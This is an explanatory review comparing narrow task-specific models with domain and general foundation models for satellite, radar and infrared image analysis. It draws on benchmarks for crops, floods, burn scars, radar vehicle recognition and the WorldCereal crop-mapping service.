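# When narrow models outperform general foundation models in remote sensing and target recognition

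## Narrow, domain-wide and general models, and how they are compared

Remote sensing is the observation of the Earth's surface from a distance, mostly by satellites, aircraft and drones. Software turns the images into maps of crops, floods or forest. Armed forces also use remote sensing to find and identify vehicles and ships, which is called automatic target recognition (ATR). Developers usually built such software by training a model on labelled examples of one task. Foundation models are instead trained once on a very large collection of images, then adapted to many tasks.

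A narrow model can outperform a much larger general one. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025) compared sixteen encoders on ten tasks that involve identifying the type of vehicle in a radar image. An encoder, or backbone, is the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numerical features. A nearest-neighbour classifier then gave each test image the label of the training image with the most similar features. A network with 11 million parameters, pretrained on radar images, averaged 60.3% accuracy, while DINOv3, a general model with 6.7 billion parameters, averaged 34.4%.

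The gap is large and favours a model about 600 times smaller. However, that model is not narrow in the usual sense, because its pretraining used no labels for any of the ten tasks. The comparison also used nearest neighbour, which takes the least compute of any way to use an encoder, so the result holds for features used without fine-tuning.

### Three kinds of model

A narrow, or task-specific, model is trained for one task on labelled data from that task. One example is *DSCA-PSPNet*, a network that outlines sugarcane fields in satellite images. Two common designs are the U-Net, a neural network that assigns a class to every pixel, and the random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, describe the workflow as choosing a design, tuning its settings and training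 it, using only data from the target task throughout.

A domain foundation model is pretrained on large amounts of one kind of sensing data, and users then adapt it to many tasks within that domain. Examples include Prithvi, pretrained on multispectral satellite images, and SARATR-X, pretrained on radar images. A general foundation model, such as DINOv3, is pretrained on very broad data, mostly images and text from the web, without targeting any sensing task.

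The boundaries between narrow, domain-wide and general models are not sharp. SARATR-X's developers started with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and continued training it on radar images. Inkawhich's 11-million-parameter network is closest to the domain-wide models, but Inkawhich calls the word "foundational" "quite loose" for radar models, whose pretraining sets often contain far fewer than a million images. In *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) set no minimum size in their criteria for a foundation model. They require large and diverse pretraining data, features that transfer, and the ability to adapt to several tasks. They consider that many radar models don't meet these criteria because their training covered a single sensor, a small region or one task.

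The word "specialized" is more confusing because it refers to different kinds of model in different papers. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report that their general model outperforms specialized systems, by which they mostly mean systems built for one task. Xu and colleagues use the word for domain foundation models, which they find often fail to beat task-specific ones. A reader of both papers could mistakenly think they agree about specialized models.

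### Pretraining without labels

Labels are expensive, especially for radar images, where experts have to check them. Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels because it computes its training targets from the images. It comes in two main forms.

Masked image modelling divides an image into square patches, hides a large share of them and trains the network to fill in what is missing. *PoseBench* (2026) describes a trade-off in what the network is trained to predict. A masked autoencoder (MAE) reconstructs the raw pixels, which forces the encoder to keep fine spatial detail. BEiT instead predicts a code from a fixed vocabulary for each hidden patch, which gives a more abstract description but loses some detail.

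View matching trains a network to produce matching features for two or more altered versions of one image, such as different crops. In the DINO family, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's own. DINOv3 trains on two large crops and eight small ones from each image. A network could produce matching features by giving the same output for every image, so the training also includes loss terms that keep the features spread out.

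The choice of alterations reflects assumptions about the data. For radar, Inkawhich used quarter turns, flips, added noise and blur. The quarter turns train the encoder to give similar features to a tank and to the same tank turned sideways. Most photographs have a fixed up and down, and Chen and colleagues point out that models trained on them may perform worse on overhead images, where objects can face any direction.

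The pretraining method also affects the results of a comparison. Encoders pretrained by masked modelling tend to do poorly with fixed weights but to catch up once retrained, while view-matching encoders do well either way. Inkawhich offers this as the reason SARATR-X, a masked model, did worse in the nearest-neighbour test than its developers' effort would suggest.

DINOv3, from Meta, combines the two forms, though its filling-in task predicts features of the hidden patches instead of pixels. The core of its training data is 1.7 billion images, selected from about 17 billion posted publicly on Instagram. As training went on, the features for whole images kept improving. But the features for individual patches, which matter most for making maps, got worse after roughly 200,000 steps, and so did segmentation, the labelling of every pixel. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with a penalty that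 keeps the pattern of similarities between patches close to that of an earlier copy of the network.

Meta also trained a version of DINOv3 on 493 million satellite images at 0.6 metres per pixel, with nearly the same settings and a shorter run. Because the two models share a design but were trained on different images, comparing them comes close to a controlled test of how much broad training data helps.

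### Models that outline and models that talk

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes a prompt and returns an outline. In the first two versions, the prompt was a click, a box or a rough mask, and the model outlined one object without naming it. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025) also accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", or an example marked with a box, and outlines every matching object. Unlike DINO, SAM 3 learned from labelled outlines, using 52 million masks covering 4 million distinct phrases, plus 1.4 billion masks that the team's software produced without human help.

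One part of SAM 3's design bears on rare targets. A separate component estimates the probability that the requested thing appears anywhere in the image, and the model multiplies every candidate's score by that probability:

$$\text{final score} = p(\text{candidate matches} \mid \text{concept present}) \times p(\text{concept present}).$$

If an image contains no bus, the scores of all bus-like shapes should fall together. The training set deliberately included many plausible but incorrect phrases. Meta's *SAM 3.1* keeps the same abilities and adds a shared memory for tracking several objects together.

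Vision-language models connect images with text. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs from the web to produce similar features for a picture and its caption. It scores how similar an image and a text are, so a user can classify an image by comparing it with a list of written labels. Others, such as GPT-4V, answer questions about an image in sentences. Both kinds allow zero-shot use, meaning use without any training examples from the task. Chen and colleagues warn that fluent text does not prove reliable visual understanding. A model trained only on optical images may describe a radar shadow as if the sun had cast it.

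### Fitting a pretrained model to a task

An adaptation recipe is the way a user fits a pretrained model to a task. Inkawhich tested five recipes and counted the trainable weights for each. The figures below are for an 86-million-parameter encoder from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

| Recipe | What the training changes | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Nothing; each image takes the label of its closest training example | 0 |
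| Linear probe | One layer that weighs the features for each class | 0.03 million |
| Multi-layer probe | Two layers, which can draw curved boundaries between classes | 1.24 million |
| LoRA | A two-layer probe plus small corrections inside the encoder | 1.35 million |
| Full fine-tuning | A two-layer probe plus every weight in the encoder | 87 million |

A probe is a small classifier on top of an encoder whose weights stay fixed. If the encoder produces 768 features per image, a linear probe for 40 vehicle types needs 768 × 40 = 30,720 weights, plus one offset per type. The probe can succeed only if the features already separate the classes.

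LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapts layers inside the encoder. It keeps a layer's large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes $(W + BA)x$ instead of $Wx$. With 768 features and a rank of 3, the value Inkawhich used, $B$ and $A$ together hold 4,608 numbers, compared with 589,824 in $W$. The user still needs access to the encoder and a machine that can train through it, which some fielded hardware cannot do.

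The adaptation method can matter more than the choice of model. The DINOv2 encoder averaged 29.5% on the ten radar tasks with nearest neighbour and 71.7% with LoRA. Inkawhich did not test the 11-million-parameter network with the more demanding methods, so the opening result does not show which model would lead after fine-tuning.

### Images that are not photographs

A colour photograph records reflected light in three broad bands: red, green and blue. A multispectral image has more bands, some of them invisible to the eye. According to NASA, the European Sentinel-2 satellites record 13 bands, from about 443 to 2,202 nanometres, with pixels 10 to 60 metres wide. The smallest pixels are about as wide as a city bus is long.

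The extra bands carry information that colour does not. In the near infrared, healthy plants are bright and water is dark, as NASA Earth Observatory's *Observing in Infrared* explains. In the shortwave infrared, newly burned land reflects strongly and wet soil looks darker. An encoder made for photographs has no input for these bands. The simplest workaround, described in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025), is to give the satellite version of DINOv3 the red, green and blue bands and drop the other ten. For a French dataset with one infrared band, Siméoni and colleagues added a fourth input by averaging the weights of the existing three. The network can then take in infrared values, but at first it treats them like a blend of visible colours. Dropping bands does not always hurt performance, and the RGB-only satellite version beat models with six or more bands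 on several benchmark tasks.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a radar in orbit with a wavelength of 5 centimetres would normally need an antenna about 4,250 metres long to show 10-metre detail. Because an antenna that long is impractical, SAR imitates one by combining echoes from many points along the flight path.

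A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image looks like a grey photograph but follows different rules. As a rule of thumb, according to NASA's *Get to Know SAR*, calm water appears black because the pulse bounces away from the sensor, while buildings and other angular metal or concrete objects appear as bright spots. Mountaintops seem to lean towards the radar because the instrument sorts echoes by distance, and a summit can be nearer to it than the mountain's base. A grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole image. An object's appearance also changes with viewing angle, wavelength and polarization, which is the plane in which the wave oscillates. Copying the single grey channel three times, as Inkawhich did, makes the image fit an encoder designed for photographs, but most of the features that distinguish a tank in a photograph are absent.

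Infrared cameras used for target detection usually record thermal infrared, which has wavelengths of 8 to 15 micrometres. This is mostly energy that objects emit, so the cameras don't need daylight. Brightness in the image depends more on temperature than on colour, so paint and markings largely disappear, and a truck with a warm engine looks different from the same truck after being parked overnight.

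### Scores

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. When some classes have far more images than others, researchers may instead calculate accuracy for each class and average the results, as Inkawhich did.

For maps, accuracy can be nearly useless. Suppose a field covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image. A model marks 80 pixels as field, and 60 of them are correct. Counting correct field pixels as true positives (TP), wrongly marked ones as false positives (FP) and missed ones as false negatives (FN):

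$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN} = \frac{60}{60 + 20 + 40} = 0.5$$

Suppose a field covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, and a model marks 80 pixels as field, 60 of them correctly. Precision, the share of marked pixels that are correct, is 60/80 = 0.75. Recall, the share of true field pixels that the model found, is 60/100 = 0.6. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67. Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, is 60/120 = 0.5, and mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes. Accuracy, the share of all pixels labelled correctly, is 99.4% for this mediocre map, but a blank map would score 99.0% because the field covers only 1% of the image.

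Pixel scores can hide missed objects. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* gives a medical example in which an algorithm finds almost all diseased tissue by volume but misses whole lesions. Similarly, if an image contains a ship of 1,000 pixels and a boat of 20, a model that marks only the ship has a pixel recall of 98% but misses half the vessels.

Object detectors are therefore scored per object. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box passes a threshold, often 0.5. Each box has a confidence score, and lowering the cut-off on that score admits more boxes, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over classes (in some benchmarks, also over several IoU thresholds). None of these metrics measures the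 false-alarm rate, which is the share of target-free inputs in which the model reports a target. At a rate of 1%, a search through a million empty images yields 10,000 false alarms.

### Test images from new places

Most studies hold back part of their data for testing, and the simplest way to choose that part is at random. But neighbouring patches of ground resemble each other, so a random split puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. The score then measures how well the model fills gaps between labelled points, which is easier than mapping a district with no labels.

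Spatial blocks are the standard remedy. *Global patterns of vascular plant alpha diversity* divided the world into squares 2,320 kilometres wide, the average distance over which its predictors remained correlated, and held out whole squares at a time. Scores can change substantially under this kind of test. In *Drone-based geospatial prediction modeling identifies Fasciola hepatica infection risk*, a 2026 study of a sheep parasite in Peru, the accuracy of a random forest fell from 0.88 to 0.62 under spatial testing. The model detected more of the infected areas (98% against 61%) but gave many more false warnings. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) found the same weakness in maps covering large regions.

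Training and test data can differ in conditions as well as location. Radar researchers use the term "extended operating conditions" when the viewing angle, background, frequency band or polarization differs between the two. One fully fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder scored 99% on 40 vehicle types under matched conditions and about 24% when the test images had busier backgrounds. Radar also has so few public datasets, as Chen and colleagues stress, that the images used to pretrain a model often overlap with the ones used to test it.

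A random split can also hide differences between models. Siméoni and colleagues used several encoders to predict forest canopy height from satellite images. On test images drawn from the same pool as the training data, the web-trained DINOv3 and an older encoder trained on satellite images both had an average error of 2.4 metres. On a separate test set from São Paulo, the satellite encoder had the lower error (5.4 metres against 5.9), but on one from the Neon dataset, DINOv3 did (2.7 metres against 2.9).

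## Crops, floods and burn scars in multispectral satellite images

IBM and NASA released Prithvi in August 2023. Its developers tested it on three datasets, covering crops, burn scars and floods. Researchers have since used these datasets to compare domain foundation models with narrow ones.

In *Foundation Models for Generalist Geospatial Artificial Intelligence*, Jakubik, Roy and colleagues (2023) describe Prithvi, a masked autoencoder with 100 million parameters. They pretrained it on more than a terabyte of Landsat and Sentinel-2 images of the contiguous United States, at 30 metres per pixel. Each example covered one place on three dates in six bands: blue, green, red, near infrared and two in the shortwave infrared. They hid 75% of each example during training.

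The crop dataset has 3,854 image tiles from across the United States, each imaged on three dates in the 2022 growing season. Its 13 classes include corn, cotton, forest and open water. The burn-scar dataset has about 800 tiles, each centred on a fire and recorded one to three months after it began. The flood dataset is Sen1Floods11, a public dataset with 446 hand-labelled tiles, at 10 metres per pixel, from 11 floods in 11 countries.

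In its developers' own tests, Prithvi barely beat a narrow model on crops, with an mIoU of 42.6 out of 100 against 42.0 for a U-Net. Jakubik and colleagues also trained the same network from random weights to measure what pretraining contributed. On burn scars, the pretrained copy reached an IoU of 73.6 on the scar class, against 72.3 for the copy without pretraining. On floods, both scored 83.0 after 500 passes through the training data. The clearer benefit of pretraining was faster training, as the pretrained copy overtook a standard transformer after 25 passes and the other copy needed 55.

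### Ten methods on the same data

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When are Foundation Models Effective?*, ran a much wider comparison on these datasets. For classical methods, they used a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before. Both classified each pixel from its band values. A second version of each also used spectral indices, which combine bands to make water or vegetation stand out, and texture statistics from the surrounding 3 × 3 pixels. They also tested a small fully connected network that worked pixel by pixel.

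The other five methods took whole images. U-Net and DeepLabv3+, which combines information at several scales, were the narrow models. ViT and SegFormer are transformers pretrained on ordinary photographs, and Prithvi was the only one of the ten methods pretrained on satellite images. The scores are mIoU out of 100 and exclude clouds for burn scars and floods.

| Method | Crops | Burn scars | Floods |
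|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 47.1 | 77.1 | 88.1 |
| Random forest, added features | 47.7 | 80.1 | 88.9 |
| XGBoost | 29.4 | 71.8 | 89.6 |
| XGBoost, added features | 31.1 | 74.6 | 90.8 |
| Fully connected network | 25.6 | 76.0 | 89.7 |
| U-Net | 52.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 46.3 | 89.6 | 83.7 |
| ViT | 39.2 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
| SegFormer | 42.0 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Prithvi | 42.7 | 85.5 | 88.5 |

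A different narrow model came first on each task. DeepLabv3+ was first on burn scars but last on floods, so the table doesn't show that every narrow model is a good choice. Xie and colleagues judged U-Net the best overall because it was strong on crops and never far behind on the other tasks.

The averages for burn scars and floods also understate some of the differences between models, because half of each score comes from the easy background class. On the burn scar class alone, DeepLabv3+ reached an IoU of 81.3, Prithvi 74.3 and the better random forest 64.2.

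When Xie and colleagues scored the same flood models again with cloud as a class, Prithvi fell from 88.5 to 58.6 and DeepLabv3+ fell to 57.0, because both missed much of the cloud. The four tree-based methods stayed between 78 and 81 and took the top four places. Prithvi's IoU on water fell only from 80.0 to 74.5, so most of its drop came from cloud.

### Why filling in patches may not help to label pixels

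Xie and colleagues explain the results by how closely pretraining resembles the final task. A language model learns by filling in missing words that people wrote, so pretraining teaches it to produce the kind of text its users want.

Masked image modelling borrows its method from language models, but its pretraining task is less like the final task. The network learns to predict pixel values, which are the input in mapping. The output is a label such as "soybean", and pretraining includes no labels. Filling in patches does teach texture, and a network that can restore half a vehicle in a sharp aerial photograph must have learned something about the shape of vehicles.

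At 10 to 30 metres per pixel there is much less texture to learn. A car is smaller than one pixel, and a cornfield and a soybean field can both look like smooth blocks. The two crops differ in how strongly they reflect each band and how that changes over the season, and the record of a single pixel contains this information. The task then resembles classifying rows in a spreadsheet, where tree-based methods often still beat deep networks. Xie and colleagues therefore expected classical methods to do well where texture matters little, and thought foundation models might be competitive where it matters more.

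The burn scar results support the argument about texture. In a single pixel, ground exposed by a fire can look like any other bare ground, and all five image models beat all five pixel-based ones by at least five points. The added features, which include local texture, raised the random forest's score by 3.0 points on burn scars and by less than one on crops and floods. But Prithvi scored lowest of the five image models, below a ViT pretrained on photographs, so its satellite pretraining gave it no visible advantage.

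Floods fit the pattern better because water's spectrum differs strongly from land's, and the top three methods all worked from single pixels, with or without a small neighbourhood. Jakubik and colleagues' comparison of the two Prithvi copies supports this: pretraining added 1.4 points on burn scars but gave no measurable gain on floods once training had run long enough.

The crop results count against the idea that spectrum and season are enough to identify crops, since U-Net beat the best pixel-based method by 4.3 points. Neighbouring pixels can help even without any texture, because a lone soybean pixel in the middle of a cornfield is probably a mistake. Xie and colleagues mention such speckled errors as a weakness of classical methods. Oddly, XGBoost scored 18 points below a random forest with the same inputs, so the gap must come from the method or its settings.

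The study has other limits. It tested the first version of Prithvi, which was pretrained only on images of the United States. It used the fine-tuned weights that Prithvi's developers had released, whereas Xie and colleagues trained or fine-tuned the other deep models for 100 epochs. The classical methods used default settings with 100 trees, so tuning might have improved their results too. All three tests used the developers' original data splits. The study did not separately test an unfamiliar region or training with few labels, the two situations where advocates of foundation models expect the largest gains.

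### Crops after the first Prithvi

Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (2024) removed one of these limits in *Prithvi-EO-2.0*. They pretrained the new version, which has up to 600 million parameters, on 4.2 million samples from around the world, each with images from four dates. The score on the same crop dataset rose from 42.7 to 50.7.

Whether the new Prithvi beats a narrow model depends on which U-Net it is compared with. Szwarcman and colleagues' U-Net scored 42.6, while Xie and colleagues' scored 52.0. That nine-point gap is larger than the gain from the old Prithvi to the new one. The U-Net in the earlier Prithvi paper scored 42.0, so 52.0 is the outlier, but it is easier to train a weak baseline by accident than a strong one. I would therefore treat the new Prithvi as roughly level with a well-trained U-Net on this dataset, and well ahead of a poorly trained one.

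A narrow model built for time series is harder to beat. The PASTIS dataset covers 18 crop types in France, with 38 to 61 images of each place over about a year. Its standard model, U-TAE, is a U-Net that also learns how much weight to give each date. It scored 52.9, against 53.4 for the 600-million-parameter Prithvi and 51.6 for the 300-million version. With a tenth of the labels, about 200 images, the order was the same and the gaps were still small: U-TAE scored 36.9, the larger Prithvi 37.4 and the smaller one 36.3. DOFA and Satlas, two foundation models that process each date separately, reached only 37.0 and 31.5 with all the labels. Both leading designs model change over time, which supports the part of Xie and colleagues' argument about season.

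Prithvi benefited more from scarce labels in another comparison, in which Szwarcman and colleagues tested it on crop types across the European Union against a video transformer trained from scratch. With all the training data, the 300-million-parameter version led by 2.9 points of F1 (84.4 against 81.5), and with a sixteenth of the data it led by 7.7 (72.2 against 64.5). Transformers trained from scratch usually need many labels, so this result is weaker evidence about narrow models in general than about that one. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the agricultural literature, where large models outperform traditional machine learning mainly when labels are scarce. It also cites AgriFM, a model pretrained on more than 25 million samples for agricultural use, which outperformed general-purpose foundation models at mapping crops and field boundaries.

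### Floods in familiar and unfamiliar places

The flood results depend heavily on where the test images come from. Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a new GeoAI foundation model for flood inundation mapping*, trained each model ten times on Sen1Floods11 and averaged the scores. On new images from the countries in the training set, U-Net scored 90.8 and Prithvi 89.6. On images from Bolivia, which they kept out of training, Prithvi scored 86.0 and U-Net 82.5. On the flooded pixels alone in the Bolivia images, Prithvi scored 76.6 and U-Net 70.6.

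Li and colleagues attribute Prithvi's lead over U-Net to its pretraining on satellite images. However, the larger of their two SegFormers, pretrained on photographs of everyday scenes, scored 85.6 in Bolivia. Satellite pretraining therefore accounts for little of the lead, though Bolivia is only one flood. Li and colleagues' U-Net also matches the 90.8 of Xie and colleagues' best XGBoost in the earlier flood table, and is well above the 87.2 of Xie and colleagues' U-Net. The scoring rules differ slightly, but classical methods now look more tied with a better-trained U-Net on floods than ahead of it.

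In *PANGAEA* (2024), a benchmark of satellite foundation models, U-Net also came first on Sen1Floods11, beating every foundation model with all, half or a tenth of the labels. The best foundation model scored 90.9 to U-Net's 91.4. Critics argued that the benchmark held the foundation models back by keeping their pretrained encoders fixed and training only the part that turns features into a map.

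In *Assessing Geo-Foundational Models for Flood Inundation Mapping*, Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues (2025) retrained every weight of Prithvi 2.0 and of DOFA, which accepts images with any number of bands. They also tested Clay, which was pretrained on about 70 million image tiles from satellites and aircraft, but kept its encoder fixed. The test data came from 19 floods, labelled by hand on images from the commercial PlanetScope satellites at 3 metres per pixel.

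On a random split of PlanetScope flood images, the foundation models Clay, DOFA and Prithvi scored 79, 78 and 75, while the best narrow model, DeepLabv3+, scored 68 and U-Net 62. On Sentinel-2 images of the same floods, the foundation models' lead mostly disappeared. Clay scored 72, DeepLabv3+ 69, DOFA 68, U-Net 67 and Prithvi 64. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that foundation models consistently outperformed the narrow models, but on Sentinel-2 two of the three trailed the best narrow model. They suggest that Sentinel-2's extra bands give narrow models enough information to do well. The pattern also fits the texture argument, because streets and small plots are visible at 3-metre resolution but mostly blur together at 10 metres.

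With only five PlanetScope training images, Clay scored 64, DOFA 35 and Prithvi 24, and with two images Clay still scored 58. On Sentinel-2, Clay led with five images (59 against 46 and 47), but DOFA led with two (45 against 37 and 23). These images are large, and five PlanetScope images contain as many pixels as 80 tiles of the more usual 256 × 256 size.

The few-label test included no narrow model, so it doesn't establish that a foundation model beats a U-Net when labels are few. Some of Clay's lead probably comes from how it was adapted. Its encoder stayed fixed, so only 26 million weights were trained, compared with about 410 million for DOFA and 650 million for Prithvi. Fully fine-tuning Clay was risky even with all the labels, with scores ranging from 30 to 81 depending on the learning rate, compared with 79 when the encoder was fixed.

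Kaushik and colleagues also held out each of the 19 floods in turn. Clay averaged 73 and U-Net 69, with the U-Net figures taken from the paper that introduced the dataset. Clay scored higher on ten floods, U-Net on eight, and they tied on one. Most of Clay's advantage came from places where U-Net did badly, such as Uzbekistan (63 against 37) and Nigeria (81 against 54). In Spain, U-Net led 82 to 70. Avoiding the worst failures may matter more than the average to someone who has to map the next flood without knowing where it will be.

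Results on radar images are similar. *Do Geospatial Foundation Models Improve SAR-Based Flood Mapping?* (Dasgupta and Zouaidi, 2026), a conference abstract, compares Prithvi, SegFormer and U-Net after training on radar images of 43 floods. All three scored about 82 on test images from the same dataset. On Sen1Floods11, which none had trained on, SegFormer scored 77.2, Prithvi 76.8 and U-Net 71.2. SegFormer was used here as a task-specific model, so a narrow transformer transferred as well as the foundation model. Pretraining on optical images added 3.4% to the radar score, while controlling the number of flood-free tiles in each training pass added about 7%.

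U-Net's performance fell relative to the other models in unfamiliar places in all three studies, though not at every site. The evidence is weaker on why, since the other models differ from U-Net in architecture and size as well as in pretraining. The models also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues found that Prithvi missed narrow channels, and *Prithvi-Complimentary Adaptive Fusion Encoder (CAFE)* (2026) reports cases in which foundation models captured only the overall flood pattern while U-Net captured the fine detail. That paper combines Prithvi's encoder with a convolutional network, the same type of network as U-Net, and the hybrid performed best on both the familiar sites and the held-out one.

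### Burn scars from a year of images

On the burn-scar dataset, Prithvi 2.0 raised the score from 86.9 to 90.5, slightly above the 89.6 of Xie and colleagues' DeepLabv3+. Szwarcman and colleagues trained no narrow model for that test, so the 90.5 and 89.6 come from different set-ups. They did include U-Nets in a harder task, grading burns into five levels of severity. Prithvi scored 31.2 and the better U-Net 28.8, and neither could reliably tell the levels apart.

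In *Annual Earth-observation embeddings encode wildfire disturbance and support simplified burned area mapping*, Knezevic, Atzberger and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the output of Tessera, a foundation model they left unchanged. Tessera condenses a year of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 observations of each 10-metre pixel into 128 numbers. Even linear models could separate burned from unburned pixels using these numbers, which is surprising because Xie and colleagues thought the task needed texture. A fire is a sudden change within the year, so a pixel's history may contain information that a single image taken after the fire lacks. The burn signal was weaker in the output of AlphaEarth, a foundation model that also takes in the surrounding landscape.

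The small models matched or exceeded equivalent ones that used pairs of images from before and after each fire, which someone has to select by hand. A model trained on US fires from 2018 to 2021 reached an F1 of 0.88 on 88 European fires from 2024 and 2025 without retraining. With no Californian fires in the small model's training data, the method recovered 97% of the reference burned area in a statewide map of California. It also found many more small and medium-sized fires than two established global products. But it did worse on fires that started near the end of the calendar year, and mapping whole regions produced systematic false alarms in some landscapes absent from its training data.

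## A pretrained model tested in the WorldCereal crop-mapping service

The European Space Agency funds WorldCereal, a free, open-source service for mapping crops anywhere in the world at 10 metres per pixel. Users pick a region and growing season, then run one of the service's models or train a new one on local field data. The intended users include national statistics offices, which often need crop figures before field surveys can supply them.

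In *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World*, Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small domain foundation model called Presto could improve on the narrow model that WorldCereal had already deployed. The results of several comparisons between Prithvi and U-Net depended on how well the researchers had trained the U-Net. WorldCereal's narrow model is a more demanding baseline because the team had built it for crop mapping and used it to map the whole world.

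Butsko and colleagues propose three steps for deploying a foundation model. Developers first write down what the application requires and what improvements they expect from the model, then choose how to adapt it, and finally test it under conditions that resemble its real use.

WorldCereal's requirements narrowed the choice of models before the team compared accuracy. Users had to be able to retrain the model on computers without graphics processors (GPUs), which large networks generally need. The maps had to cover the 2024/25 season, but the labels ended in 2021. Of about 1.3 million labelled points in 176 countries, 40% were in the United States, Spain and Belgium. The team therefore needed a model that worked in unfamiliar years and countries.

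### The narrow model already in service

The deployed model is CatBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, as XGBoost does. It classifies one pixel at a time from features that experts designed, which Van Tricht, Degerickx and colleagues (2023), in *WorldCereal*, describe in detail. One example is the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI), computed from a pixel's reflectance in the near-infrared (NIR) and red bands:

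$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR} - \text{red}}{\text{NIR} + \text{red}}$$

Healthy leaves reflect near infrared strongly and absorb red light, so NDVI rises as a crop grows and falls as it ripens. For each vegetation index, the model received summary statistics for the year, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For NDVI it also received six values spread across the season. Other features described radar echoes, altitude, slope and location. The team shifted the coordinates at random during training to make the model less likely to memorise particular places.

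For cropland, the team trained a separate CatBoost model for each large biogeographical region, roughly one per continent. They had too few labels to do the same for individual crops, so each crop model covered the whole world. They checked the 2021 cropland map against 50,000 randomly placed sites. The map had a precision of 88.5% and a recall of 92.1%.

### Presto and why the team chose it

Presto's encoder has 402,000 parameters, about 250 times fewer than the first Prithvi. Tseng, Cartuyvels and colleagues pretrained it on 21.5 million records from around the world, each covering one 10-metre pixel over 12 months (*Lightweight, Pre-trained Transformers for Remote Sensing Timeseries*, 2023). Each record combines Sentinel-2 bands, Sentinel-1 radar, weather, NDVI and land-cover classes with the pixel's elevation and coordinates. The model receives no information about neighbouring pixels.

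Presto is a masked autoencoder, like Prithvi, but its masking suits time series. For each record, the training procedure hides either random values, every value from certain sensors, a run of consecutive months, or scattered months, and the network reconstructs what is missing. Xie and colleagues argued that filling in image patches mostly teaches texture. Filling in a pixel's missing months, however, requires the network to learn how plants, weather and radar echoes change together over a year. It also prepares the model for real satellite records, in which clouds leave gaps.

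The encoder condenses each record into 128 numbers. Tseng and colleagues trained a linear probe with 129 weights on those numbers for three mapping tasks in Kenya, Brazil and Togo. It averaged an F1 of 0.84, against 0.80 for the previous best method and 0.44 for a random forest. Pretraining did not help on a task that identified tree species from a single radar image, where the same network did slightly better when it started from random weights. Tseng and colleagues suspect that one image from one sensor was too unlike the pretraining data.

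Butsko and colleagues chose Presto because its inputs came closest to those WorldCereal already processed and because it needs little computing power. On one task, fine-tuning took less than six minutes on a 2017 laptop's processor. Encoding a year of data takes about 38 million multiply-add operations, compared with 890 million for AnySat, another domain foundation model for satellite data. Butsko and colleagues report no accuracy scores for the alternatives, so their test doesn't show whether Presto was the most accurate foundation model available.

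Presto's pretraining used the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image in each period, at an earlier processing level than the cloud-free images in WorldCereal's pipeline. Because the data did not match perfectly, the team tried an extra round of self-supervised pretraining on WorldCereal's own data before fine-tuning.

### Unseen countries and an unseen year

Butsko and colleagues split the labelled points in three ways. The random split held back 20% of the points. The geographic split held back whole countries, which for cropland were Argentina, Ethiopia, Latvia, Nigeria, Spain and Tanzania. The temporal split held back 2021, the latest year with labels. They retrained every model for each split.

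The researchers also trained CatBoost directly on the satellite time series, without the expert features, and trained Presto's network from random weights. The scores below are F1 scores. No deployed model existed for the crop-type task, which sorts pixels into eight classes.

| Model | Cropland: random | Cropland: new countries | Cropland: new year | Crop types: random | Crop types: new countries | Crop types: new year |
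|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed CatBoost, expert features | 0.856 | 0.810 | 0.830 | – | – | – |
| CatBoost, raw time series | 0.828 | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.728 | 0.563 | 0.649 |
| Presto from random weights | 0.810 | 0.705 | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.620 | 0.646 |
| Presto, pretrained | 0.861 | 0.829 | 0.886 | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.686 |
| Presto, extra pretraining | 0.861 | 0.826 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.645 | 0.674 |

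On random cropland data, pretrained Presto led the deployed model, CatBoost with expert features, by only 0.005. The lead grew to 0.019 in new countries and 0.056 in the new year, 2021. However, CatBoost without the expert features scored 0.874 in 2021, only 0.012 behind Presto. Most of Presto's lead that year therefore reflects a weakness of the expert features, which a narrow model could drop. But in new countries, the expert features raised CatBoost's score from 0.777 to 0.810.

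The effect of pretraining is clearer. Without it, the same network scored below the deployed CatBoost on all three cropland splits. Pretraining raised its score by 0.051 on the random split, 0.080 in the new year and 0.124 in new countries, so it helped most where the test data differed most from the labeled training data.

For crop types, much of the pretrained model's lead over CatBoost did not come from pretraining. Presto started from random weights beat CatBoost by 0.054 on random data and 0.057 in new countries, about two-thirds of that lead. The whole lead depended on pretraining only in the new year. The baseline was also weaker because it was CatBoost on raw time series, and a CatBoost model with features designed for crop types might have done better.

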